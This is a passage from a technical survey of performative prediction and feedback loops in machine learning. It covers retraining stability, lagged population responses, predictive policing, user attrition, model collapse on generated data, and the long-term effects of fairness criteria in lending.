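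Their result uses *regret*, a standard measure in online learning. Regret after T rounds is the total loss of the models that the company deployed minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm has *no regret* if regret/T goes to zero as T grows. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the company runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then draws at random from the T models it produced, the mixture is stable to within regret/T. This means that on the data that arise under the mixture, no single model would do better on average by more than that amount. They assume that the loss is bounded, but they assume nothing about how people respond.

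Ordinary retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses if the company fits each model to all the data so far instead of only the latest round. In the example with the jump at ½, retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the company uses all the data, the models are 0, 1, ½, 1/3, ½, 2/5, ½, 3/7, and so on, which converges to ½. The mixture of these models is nearly stable and, in this case, nearly optimal.

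Farina and Perdomo state that this does not hold in general. The stability guarantee compares the mixture with other models on data that the mixture produced, so it has the weakness that Miller and colleagues identified. In the example of the platform's effort, gradient descent also has no regret and also drifts towards zero effort and zero earnings. Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of response make stable models optimal.

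The method can also require many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue that deployments are often the scarcest resource, since a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a convex loss and a model with d parameters, they give an algorithm that finds a mixture stable to within a tolerance τ after roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments. It repeatedly cuts away part of the space of models. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better when τ is small.

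For ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The general guarantee for gradient descent improves only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the same tolerance would take about a million deployments. But the number given by the formula grows with the number of parameters, so a recommender with a million parameters would need millions of deployments. At a few dozen releases a year, the result is useful only for small models, or for large ones in which the company adjusts a few parameters.

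The same paper connects mixtures with the original theorem by showing that, if εL/m is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. The mixture must satisfy a slightly stronger form of stability, which the new algorithm provides.

### Populations with memory

So far, D(θ) has depended only on the model now in use. A loan applicant who spent last year improving the figures that the old model looked at does not start afresh when the bank changes its criteria. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model:

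dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The *transition map* Tr is analogous to P(s′ | s, a) in a Markov decision process, with the whole distribution as the state.

If a company keeps the same model in place, the population may eventually stop changing. Brown and colleagues call a distribution d_θ a *fixed point* for the model θ if Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ. A model and a distribution form a *stable pair* if the distribution is a fixed point for the model and the model is the best fit to the distribution. The *long-term performative risk* from the previous section is the model's risk on its fixed point:

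long-term PR(θ) = Risk(θ, d_θ).

This definition requires d_θ to be unique. Brown and colleagues ensure this by assuming that any two starting distributions move closer together in every round under the same model. The assumption fails if, for instance, people who leave a platform never come back, because the final audience then depends on how many had left before the model was deployed.

Memory makes retraining harder to stabilise. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the outcome y is a single number, the loss is the squared error, and the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ. Retraining sets θ to the latest outcome, so each round replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ, and the sequence converges only if ε is below ½. Without the memory term εy, each round would replace θ with 1 + εθ, and the sequence would converge for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, θ would settle at 2.5 without memory, but with memory it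 grows by more than 20% a round.

In this example, waiting for the population to settle before each retraining does not help. For a fixed θ and ε = 0.6, the outcome settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so the gap between successive models grows, and waiting only makes each step larger. When retraining does converge, the convergence rate that Brown and colleagues guarantee is faster for retraining in every round than for waiting. Waiting can still save work, since a company may need to fit fewer models.

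Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to populations with memory, again without assumptions about how the population responds. They call a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data. This definition takes the population's history as given, so the platform in the trust example counts as stable if it always publishes sensational content, even though sober content would earn it more than twice as much in the long run.

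### What a short test can miss

Memory also means that a company may have to wait a long time to see the full effect of a new model. Brown and colleagues describe a simple form of lag:

dₜ = (1 − λ)dₜ₋₁ + λD(θₜ).

In each round, a share λ of the remaining gap between the population and its eventual response closes. If the company keeps one model in place for k rounds, the share of the response that it can see is

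1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ.

With λ = 0.1, this is 41% after 5 rounds and 88% after 20. Risk is an average over cases, so the part of the loss caused by the response appears at the same rate.

Suppose a new model lowers the loss by 2 points on the existing population, but the population's response to it eventually raises the loss by 4. In the long run, the new model's loss is 2 points higher than the old model's.

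| Rounds since deployment | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the response visible | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| Change in loss from the old model | −1.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2 |

A company that stops the test after five rounds will adopt the worse model, because the better one is ahead only from the seventh round on. A larger sample would not help either. The company needs a longer test or an estimate of λ. If it knew that λ was 0.1 and the immediate gain was 2 points, it could calculate that the 1.6 points lost since then were 41% of the total loss, and so predict the final result from five rounds of data.

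Lag can also make retraining look as if it has converged when it has not, because each model is almost the same as the last. If the coin has the same lag, with λ = 0.1, and the model is retrained in every round, the stable model is still 0.143. But the distance to it shrinks by only 7% a round instead of 70%, so removing 99% of it takes 64 rounds instead of four.

People may respond at different speeds. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, some groups react to the current model, while others act strategically on outdated information and react to the previous model or an even older one. A loan applicant without good advice may work hard to meet criteria that the bank has already dropped. A short test would mostly measure the behaviour of the best-informed applicants.

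Tests are often small as well as short, because companies try a new model on a limited group before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when both the test group and the wider population react to the model's predictions. One of their examples is a navigation app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group's behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. Retraining on the test group would then make the model appear to keep improving while it became less suitable for everyone else.

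Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on the resulting error, which depend on the sample size and the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour. Using German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017, they consider a job centre that assigns people to training according to their predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the job centre assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere. These are worst-case limits, so they do not show that a typical pilot is misleading in this way.

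### When the world also changes by itself

In all these models, the company is the only source of change. In practice, seasons, laws and competitors also affect the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − wₜ)D(θ) + wₜPₜ.

Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and wₜ, between 0 and 1, is its weight in round t. The stable and optimal models can now change from one round to the next, so Lee and Zrnic ask how closely retraining follows a moving model rather than whether it converges to a fixed one.

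Outside influences weaken the feedback. If wₜ is the share of the data that comes from an outside source in round t, retraining reduces the distance to that round's stable model to at most (1 − wₜ)εL/m of what it was. When half the data come from the outside source, retraining can tolerate a response twice as strong as before. Hardt's example with β = 1.5 and no penalty grew without limit. With w = ½ its ratio is 0.75, so it converges if the outside source stays the same. The penalty δ = 1 also reduced the ratio to 0.75, but the company had to choose to apply it.

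However, the stable model can change from round to round. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra performative risk of retraining, compared with deploying each round's stable model, is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model travels. Retraining therefore keeps up well when the outside source changes slowly, but when the source changes quickly, the bound becomes large and retraining can do badly.

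For example, take Hardt's model with α = 1, β = 1.5 and w = ½, and let the outside source have an average outcome of f* in odd rounds and 2f* in even rounds. The stable model is 4f* in odd rounds and 6f* in even ones. Retraining always uses the previous round's data, so it eventually deploys about 5.1f* in odd rounds and 4.9f* in even ones, raising its predictions when it should lower them. A company that always used 5f* instead of retraining would be closer to the stable model in every round.

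Outside change also makes it harder to tell how much of a shift the model has caused. In Hardt's two-round measurement, the penalised models moved by 0.5 and then by 0.375, which gave the correct β of 1.5. If the stable signal had grown by 10% between the two rounds, the second move would have been 0.425 and the same calculation would have given 1.7, because the company would have attributed to its model a change that would have happened anyway.

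## Feedback loops that reinforce their own errors

A model can distort the data used to train its successor by changing which cases enter the records, or by changing the world that the records describe. A bank that turns down an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. When a high interest rate causes a default, the bank's record of it is accurate. Lending to a few applicants whom it would normally reject would show the bank how often such people repay, but more data would not undo the defaults that the bank has caused.

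### Where a loop can close

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, name five points at which a decision can feed back into the system that made it. They simulated each loop on a platform that decides whether to recommend one item to each of 1,000 users from two groups.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
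|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant | One group fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinion | Interests moved to opposite extremes |
| Feature | What the system measures about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
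| Outcome | The event that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions moved about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people who got loans | Errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |

The ML model loop changes only the records, and the feature loop can change a measurement without changing the person. The other three change people, events or the population the system serves.

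In these simulations, the feature loop reduced an error because each recommendation brought in accurate new information about the user. The individual loop amplified the initial difference between the groups. The outcome loop created an error where there had been none, because people clicked more on whatever the platform recommended. The ML model loop eventually corrected its errors, but only because noise in the measurements sometimes led the platform to recommend the item to the less interested group.

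Engineers call a feedback loop positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it counteracts one. Pagan and colleagues warn against assuming that positive loops are unstable and negative ones stable. In the previous section, retraining converged in the coin example, where the feedback was positive, but alternated forever in the example with the jump at ½, where it was negative.

### Patrols that generate their own records

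Predictive policing programs use past incidents to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two districts, A and B, and one officer. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Each day, the police

1. draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back,
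2. send the officer to the district of that colour, where the officer finds an incident with probability λ_A or λ_B, the district's true crime rate, and
3. add a ball of the same colour if the officer finds one.

The district without an officer adds no balls to the urn. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so the urn should end up with red and black balls in the ratio λ_A to λ_B.

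If x is the share of red balls, A receives a share x of the patrols, and its expected share of new records is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

When the crime rates are equal, this is x. New records then match the existing split on average, so the urn has no tendency to move towards ½. Its final share of red balls is random, and the distribution of that share depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the final share will probably be within a few percentage points of 62%, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

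When the crime rates differ, the district with more crime has a larger share of the new records than of the existing ones. Its share of patrols therefore tends to rise, and in the limit it receives all of them. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district should get 52% of patrols but ends up with 100%.

The split of patrols can approach this limit extremely slowly. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the number of records from A grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number from B. If both districts start with the same large number of records, B's total would have to grow by a factor of about 30 billion before B received 90% of the patrols. Larger differences in crime speed this up, as does deleting old records, because new ones then carry more weight. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and the busier district ended up with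 all the patrols within 1,000 days.

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can report them wherever the officer is. If residents report crimes at the true rates, these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. The table shows the share of patrols that the Oakland district with the most recorded incidents receives in Ensign and colleagues' model when it is paired with each of two other districts.

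| | Paired with the district with the second most records | Paired with a randomly chosen district |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Limit using only incidents that officers find | 100% | 100% |
| Limit when residents' reports have equal weight | 59.9% | 65.9% |

The police could avoid the problem by counting visits as well as incidents. An officer who finds 9 incidents in 90 visits to A and 1 in 10 visits to B has found the same rate in both. The urn contains only the 9 and the 1. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds an incident, and adding the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. The chances of adding a record are then

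A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x.

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. In the example, the police keep 10% of the 9 records from A and 90% of the single record from B, which is 0.9 of a record from each on average. This discards most of the data. Weighting every record by the inverse of the patrol rate would serve the same purpose. Either method works only if officers keep visiting both districts and find crime in proportion to its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reports are often skewed by area and type of crime, in which case the correction may not work.

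Ensign and colleagues took past incident counts for the three Oakland districts (609, 379 and 7) and estimates of daily drug use there (3.69, 2.82 and 2.36) from data in a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They simulated everything else, including the patrols and all the new incidents. They also ran the prediction model behind PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 one-year simulations. The share of patrols it sent to each district varied widely between runs, but with the correction the shares fluctuated around the right values.

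Lum and Isaac's study was a simulation too, so neither study observed police acting on the predictions. In the Oakland data, the busiest district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one, but only 1.6 times the estimated drug use. Earlier patrols may explain part of this gap, but the figures do not show that a prediction program caused it.

### Users who leave after bad service

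A company can also lose data because the people who would have supplied it have left. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service whose users belong to several groups. If group k has nₖ users and the model's risk for them is Rₖ, the number in the next round is

nₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where ν(R) is the share of users who stay when their risk is R, and bₖ is the number who join. The company then fits a new model to the data from its current users. A group with a high loss shrinks, so it has less weight in the next fit, and its loss rises further.

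In one example, the model predicts a single number θ for everybody. The right value is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, the loss is the squared error, and ν(R) = e^(−R). If the groups are equally large, the best θ is 0, and each group has a loss of 1. Suppose instead that one group starts with 190 users and the other with 127, and that 100 people join each group in every round.

| Round | 0 | 10 | 20 |
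|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the larger group | 190 | 298 | 624 |
| Users in the smaller group | 127 | 116 | 106 |
| Prediction θ | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Loss for the larger group | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Loss for the smaller group | 1.44 | 2.07 | 2.92 |
| Average loss over current users | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

By round 20, only about 5% of the smaller group stay for another round, and nearly all its members are newcomers. Meanwhile, the company's average loss has almost halved and its total number of users has more than doubled. Serving both groups equally would have kept the total at about 316. A company that looked further ahead but cared only about its number of users would therefore have no reason to change course, because the harm falls on the smaller group while the total grows.

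Small imbalances do not always grow. Hashimoto and colleagues consider K groups that are equally large and have the same risk R. For a strongly convex loss, they prove that this balance is unstable if

ρ > K(1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|.

Here ρ measures how much a small change in the mix of users can alter the groups' losses once the company has refitted the model, and |ν′(R)| is how sharply retention falls as the loss rises. Amplification therefore requires groups with conflicting needs and users who are quick to leave. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.44, so the balance is unstable. Each round multiplies a small gap between the groups by 3/e, or about 1.10. A third of this factor comes from users who would have stayed anyway, and the rest from the change in the model.

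If the company knew who belonged to which group, it could minimise the highest group risk directly. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that it does not know, and propose *distributionally robust optimisation*. Instead of the average loss on the data distribution P, the company minimises the worst average loss on any distribution Q that is close to P:

R_robust(θ) = max E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from Q and the χ² distance from P to Q at most r.

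The χ² distance is the average squared relative difference between the probabilities under Q and P. If every group makes up at least a share α of the users, setting r = (1/α − 1)² guarantees that R_robust is at least as high as every group's risk. The company therefore lowers an upper bound on all the groups' risks when it lowers R_robust.

In practice, the company can choose a threshold η and minimise the average of (ℓ − η)² across all cases, counting a case as zero if its loss ℓ is not above η. In round 0 of the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives θ ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary average. Both groups then have a loss close to 1, so the smaller group no longer has more reason to leave than the larger one.

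Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to retype tweets with the system's help, rate it and say whether they would keep using it. They then used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. The robust objective raised median satisfaction among people typing the African-American tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the others. The workers typed assigned tweets, and nobody measured whether they came back. This is evidence that the model's quality affects how willing people say they are to stay, but the feedback loop was again simulated.

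The robust objective can also give too much weight to noisy cases, because a mislabelled example has a high loss, as a neglected user does. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the high-loss cases may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Models trained on generated text and images

As people publish more AI-generated text and images, companies that collect training data from the web will gather more of their own models' output. Researchers who study this loop usually assume that the distribution of human-made data stays the same, and examine whether later models represent it less accurately. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this decline *model collapse*. Rare content disappears in the early stage, and by the late stage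 the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Finite samples alone can cause model collapse. An expression that occurs in one out of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. If it is absent and the next model reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly, that model will never produce the expression, and no later model trained only on generated text can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute errors to models that cannot represent the true distribution and to imperfect training procedures.

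They also prove that repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to its own output drives the variance to zero with probability 1. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from a sample of fixed size, drawn entirely from the previous generation's fitted distribution. The variance collapses even though each estimate of it is unbiased. In one dimension, the typical variance halves about every 70 generations with samples of 100, and about every 700,000 with samples of a million, so the theorem doesn't imply that collapse will be fast. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint in the mixing proportions that the theory assumes.

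Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the original model on that dataset, and repeated the process. With no real data after the first generation, performance on real text worsened, and later models produced some sentences that the first would never have written. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly. However, they trained for five passes over the data in the version without real text and ten in the version with it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real data.

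Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new data normally join the old instead of replacing them. They compare the two cases in a sequence of linear regressions, each fitted to data that earlier regressions generated. Each fit adds some random error to the previous model. If the data accumulate, the i-th batch is 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The table gives the total squared error as a multiple of the first model's, with each batch the size of the original dataset.

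| Training data for model i | Error added | After 10 models | After 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the latest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| i batches from the latest model | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| The real data and every generated batch so far | 1/i² | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded in this model, but the bound is 64% above the error of the first regression, which used only real data. The middle row shows that a growing dataset is not enough to bound the error if the company throws away the real data.

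Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters that they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose when generated stories replaced the originals, though more slowly when the replacement dataset grew. When generated stories were added to the originals instead, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether a model stays close to its original data, whoever wrote them. Accumulating data also kept the loss roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, it slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

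*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real distribution, and examines how much training data would prevent it. In the linear example, a company that used only generated data could keep the error bounded by training model i on i² batches, but the hundredth model would then need 10,000 times the original amount of data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can fill the training set with so much generated data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. It also describes training each model on the original data plus output from only the latest model, which avoids collapse if the generated share is small.

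Hardt (2026) studies what happens when fresh real data keep arriving and act as the stable signal described in the previous section. He assumes unlimited samples and perfect fitting, which excludes the sampling errors that drive collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' theory. Under these assumptions, a model trained entirely on its own output does not change. If each round's training set is 10% fresh real data and 90% output from the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by 10% each round.

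Recovery is much slower if the company also keeps all its old data, because the old generated data dilute the new real data. With the same 10% share of real data among each round's additions, the distance eventually falls only as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Accumulating data limits the damage from sampling errors in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, but in Hardt's model it slows the correction of errors that were there at the start.

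Training on generated data can even help under some conditions. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a dataset with a regular structure, much as a language might become more systematic as each generation learns it from the last. The theory covers only linear networks so far and, according to the paper, needs extending to nonlinear ones.

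## Lending, selection and aid in populations that change

A borrower's credit score rises when she repays a loan and falls when she defaults. A bank's loans therefore change the scores that it and other lenders will use in later decisions. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study how such changes depend on *fairness criteria*, which require a decision-maker to treat two groups alike by some measure. They find that a criterion meant to help a disadvantaged group can lower the group's average score. Researchers had previously judged such criteria mostly by the decisions themselves.

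### One round of lending

In their model, a share π(x) of the group has score x, the bank lends to people with that score with probability τ(x), and a loan changes the borrower's score by Δ(x) on average. The group's average score then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores. Liu and colleagues speak of improvement if Δμ is positive, stagnation if it is zero, and decline or *active harm* if it is negative.

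The bank's profit and the borrower's score both depend on the chance of repayment, but the bank and the borrower need not break even at the same chance. In a made-up example, a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, while repaying raises the borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%, and the borrower at 67%. The example has two groups, a disadvantaged group A of 100 people and a group B of 900.

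| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Bank's profit per loan | Change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 80% | +0.5 | +35 |
| 70% | 30% | 20% | −0.5 | +5 |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | −1.5 | −25 |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | −2.5 | −55 |

A bank that only maximises profit lends to everyone in the top row and nobody else. *Demographic parity* requires it to lend to the same share of each group. *Equality of opportunity* requires equal *true-positive rates*, which here means that, among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. Under either criterion, the bank still maximises profit within the constraint. Because B is so much larger than A, it keeps lending to 80% of B and gives A enough extra loans to comply.

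| Rule | Share of A that gets loans | Bank's total profit | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 370 | +7.0 |
| Equality of opportunity | 69% | 326 | +3.7 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 300 | −2.0 |
| Highest average score for A | 50% | 355 | +8.5 |

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans, and call the result the *outcome curve*. Because the bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay, the curve rises, flattens and then falls. In the example it peaks at 50%. It is back down to +7.0, the value under maximum profit, at 56% and reaches zero at 76%. Between 56% and 76%, A gains less than it would from a bank that ignored fairness. Liu and colleagues call this *relative harm*. Above 76%, A's average score falls.

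"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each cause a group's average score to improve, stagnate or decline, and that in some settings only demographic parity causes decline. Under a mild assumption, it also proves that maximising profit never causes decline. In the lending example, this is because every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Experiments on FICO credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory under several assumptions about profits and score changes.

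The last row of the table shows an alternative they suggest, which maximises the group's gain directly while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This requires an accurate estimate of Δ. It also does not close the gap between the groups in this example, because B gains 28 points under all four rules.

Liu and colleagues find that the fairness criteria cause decline in fewer cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying. In the example, if the people to whom the bank gives a 50% chance of repaying actually repay 70% of the time, demographic parity would raise A's average score by 4 points instead of lowering it by 2.

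The model also assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) compares this "one-sided" assumption with two others, in which refused applicants either improve their scores or lose motivation and see their scores fall. The choice of assumption can greatly affect a lending policy's long-term outcome, and in the one-sided case the policies' short-term effects on unfairness differed from their long-term effects. The effect of refusals can also change how the policies in the example rank for A. If each refusal lowered a score by 20 points, A's average would fall by 9 points under maximum profit and by 6 under demographic parity. Demographic parity is better for A than maximum profit whenever a refusal lowers a score by more than 15 points.

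### Gaps that persist over many rounds

Liu and colleagues analyse only one round because a system's designer usually knows when it will next be reviewed, and because other economic changes may dominate over longer periods. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated lending to two groups with a fixed pool of applicants. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), these simulations showed that a one-step analysis can fail to predict the long-term result. A lender that equalised opportunity at each step harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender that maximised profit did not.

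People may also become qualified or stop being qualified over many rounds of decisions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) studies the share of each group that is qualified when an institution repeatedly applies the best cutoff for current conditions, with or without a fairness constraint. If people's responses and the cutoffs vary continuously with these qualification rates, there is at least one equilibrium, at which the rates stay constant. There may be several, so two groups that respond alike can settle at different rates if they start at different rates. Even if there is only one equilibrium, it may be unstable, and the rates can oscillate around it.

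Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, use a model from evolutionary game theory in which people copy whatever has worked for others in their own group. Let q be a group's qualification rate, and let W₁ and W₀ be the average payoffs of its qualified and unqualified members. In the next round, the rate is

q′ = qW₁ / (qW₁ + (1 − q)W₀).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of being qualified, q/(1 − q), by W₁/W₀. The payoffs depend on whether the institution accepts a person, and are the same for both groups. If the institution accepts the same share of qualified people in each group, and also the same share of unqualified people, W₁/W₀ is the same for both groups. The ratio between their odds then never changes, even though the institution satisfies *equalised odds*, a stricter criterion than equality of opportunity. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other are qualified at the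 start, the odds are 4 and 1, and the first group's odds will always be four times the second's. The gap in percentage points can close only if both rates approach 0% or both approach 100%.

Demographic parity can make matters worse. Suppose a qualified person gets a payoff of 3 if accepted and 2 if rejected, and an unqualified person gets 7 if accepted and 1 if rejected. Everyone prefers acceptance, but people who expect to be accepted do better if they don't work to qualify. Test scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people. The groups are equally large, and the institution accepts 65% of all applicants.

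| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified at the start | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Qualified after one round with the same cutoff for both | 83.5% | 55.9% | 27.6 points |
| Qualified after one round with equal acceptance rates | 86.9% | 48.6% | 38.3 points |

To accept 65% of group 2, the institution has to lower that group's cutoff. It then accepts 35% of the group's unqualified members, compared with 11% in group 1. This reduces the incentive to qualify in group 2, which already has the lower qualification rate.

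If people instead needed some prospect of acceptance before they would invest in qualifying, a lower cutoff could have the opposite effect. Researchers mostly have to assume the response, because a typical dataset records a population at only one time. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) starts from real data and draws the population's response at random. In 7 of the 20 draws in one set, the gap between the groups was larger at the end than at the start. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses Raab and Liu's model to test a limit on how fast the groups' acceptance rates, equal at first, can diverge if nobody updates the classifier.

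### Learning to give up immediate gains

The classifiers in Raab and Liu's study are myopic, although some also have to satisfy a fairness constraint. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, ask whether an algorithm can learn to anticipate the population's response without knowing it beforehand. They describe the task as a Markov decision process:

- The state sₜ is the joint distribution of features, qualifications and group membership.
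- The action aₜ is a classifier, which in the experiments consists of one cutoff for each group.
- The loss L(s, a) measures the classifier's immediate performance, and the disparity D(s, a) measures how unequally it treats the groups. Both lie between 0 and 1.

The algorithm then has to

minimise E[Σ L(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ D(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ a chosen limit,

where both sums run over H steps without discounting. Since the limit applies to the total, the algorithm may accept more disparity now in exchange for less later.

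In the main experiments, the loss is one minus the share of the population that is both qualified and accepted. False positives do not directly increase this loss, so accepting everyone minimises the immediate loss and also satisfies demographic parity. But people who know they will be accepted anyway have less reason to become qualified.

Suppose that half the population is qualified and the payoffs are the same as in the previous example. If the institution accepts everyone, its loss is 0.50 now, but only 30% are qualified in the next round, and the loss rises to 0.70. If it uses a cutoff of 0, it accepts 84% of qualified people and 16% of unqualified ones. Its loss is then 0.58 now and 0.50 in the next round, when 59% are qualified. Over the two rounds, the total loss is 1.08 with the cutoff and 1.20 without it. Eventually, the loss per round approaches 0.16 with the cutoff and 1 without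 it.

Yin and colleagues compare their algorithms with four myopic baselines. At each step, the baselines use gradient descent to reduce one of these objectives on the current population:

| Baseline | Objective |
|---|---|
| Myopic | Average loss |
| Myopic-Fair | (1 − λ) × average loss + λ × disparity |
| Maxmin | Loss of the group with the highest loss |
| Maxmin-Fair | (1 − λ) × loss of the group with the highest loss + λ × disparity |

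The weight λ is ½ in the reported experiments. The Myopic baseline is a form of repeated risk minimisation, and the two Maxmin baselines resemble the robust objective that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed for services that lose neglected users.

One of the dynamics-aware algorithms, L-UCBFair, estimates the total future reward and disparity from each choice and adds a bonus for choices it has rarely tried. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its extra loss and excess disparity over K episodes grow no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the averages per episode go to zero. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, and the experiments use a neural network to approximate such features. The other algorithm, R-TD3, adapts a standard deep reinforcement-learning method and has no such guarantee. At step t of an H-step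 episode, it weights disparity by t/H and loss by 1 − t/H, so disparity matters more towards the end.

The best-known experiment uses the Adult dataset, which records people's incomes and personal characteristics. The two groups are men and women, and people count as qualified if they earn more than $50,000 a year. At each step, Yin and colleagues reweight the records to match the current qualification rates and fit a new model that turns each person's characteristics into a score. The data thus determine how scores relate to qualifications, but the evolutionary model determines how qualification rates change. They ran every method from the same 16 starting states, in episodes of 150 steps, with demographic parity as the fairness criterion.

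The myopic baselines led to unequal qualification rates between the groups. Both dynamics-aware algorithms gave up some true positives early in the episode, moved both groups towards high qualification rates, and had a lower average loss over the 150 steps. Myopic-Fair also increasingly violated demographic parity. Accepting everyone would have minimised its stated objective, so its gradient steps apparently did not find the best immediate policy.

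The sacrifice is clearest in a synthetic environment that Yin and colleagues built so that higher acceptance rates lead to lower qualification rates. In episodes of 100 steps, the myopic policies drove both groups towards low qualification, while the dynamics-aware algorithms moved them towards high qualification. The experiment shows that an algorithm can discover such a trade-off, but not whether a bank or a school faces one.

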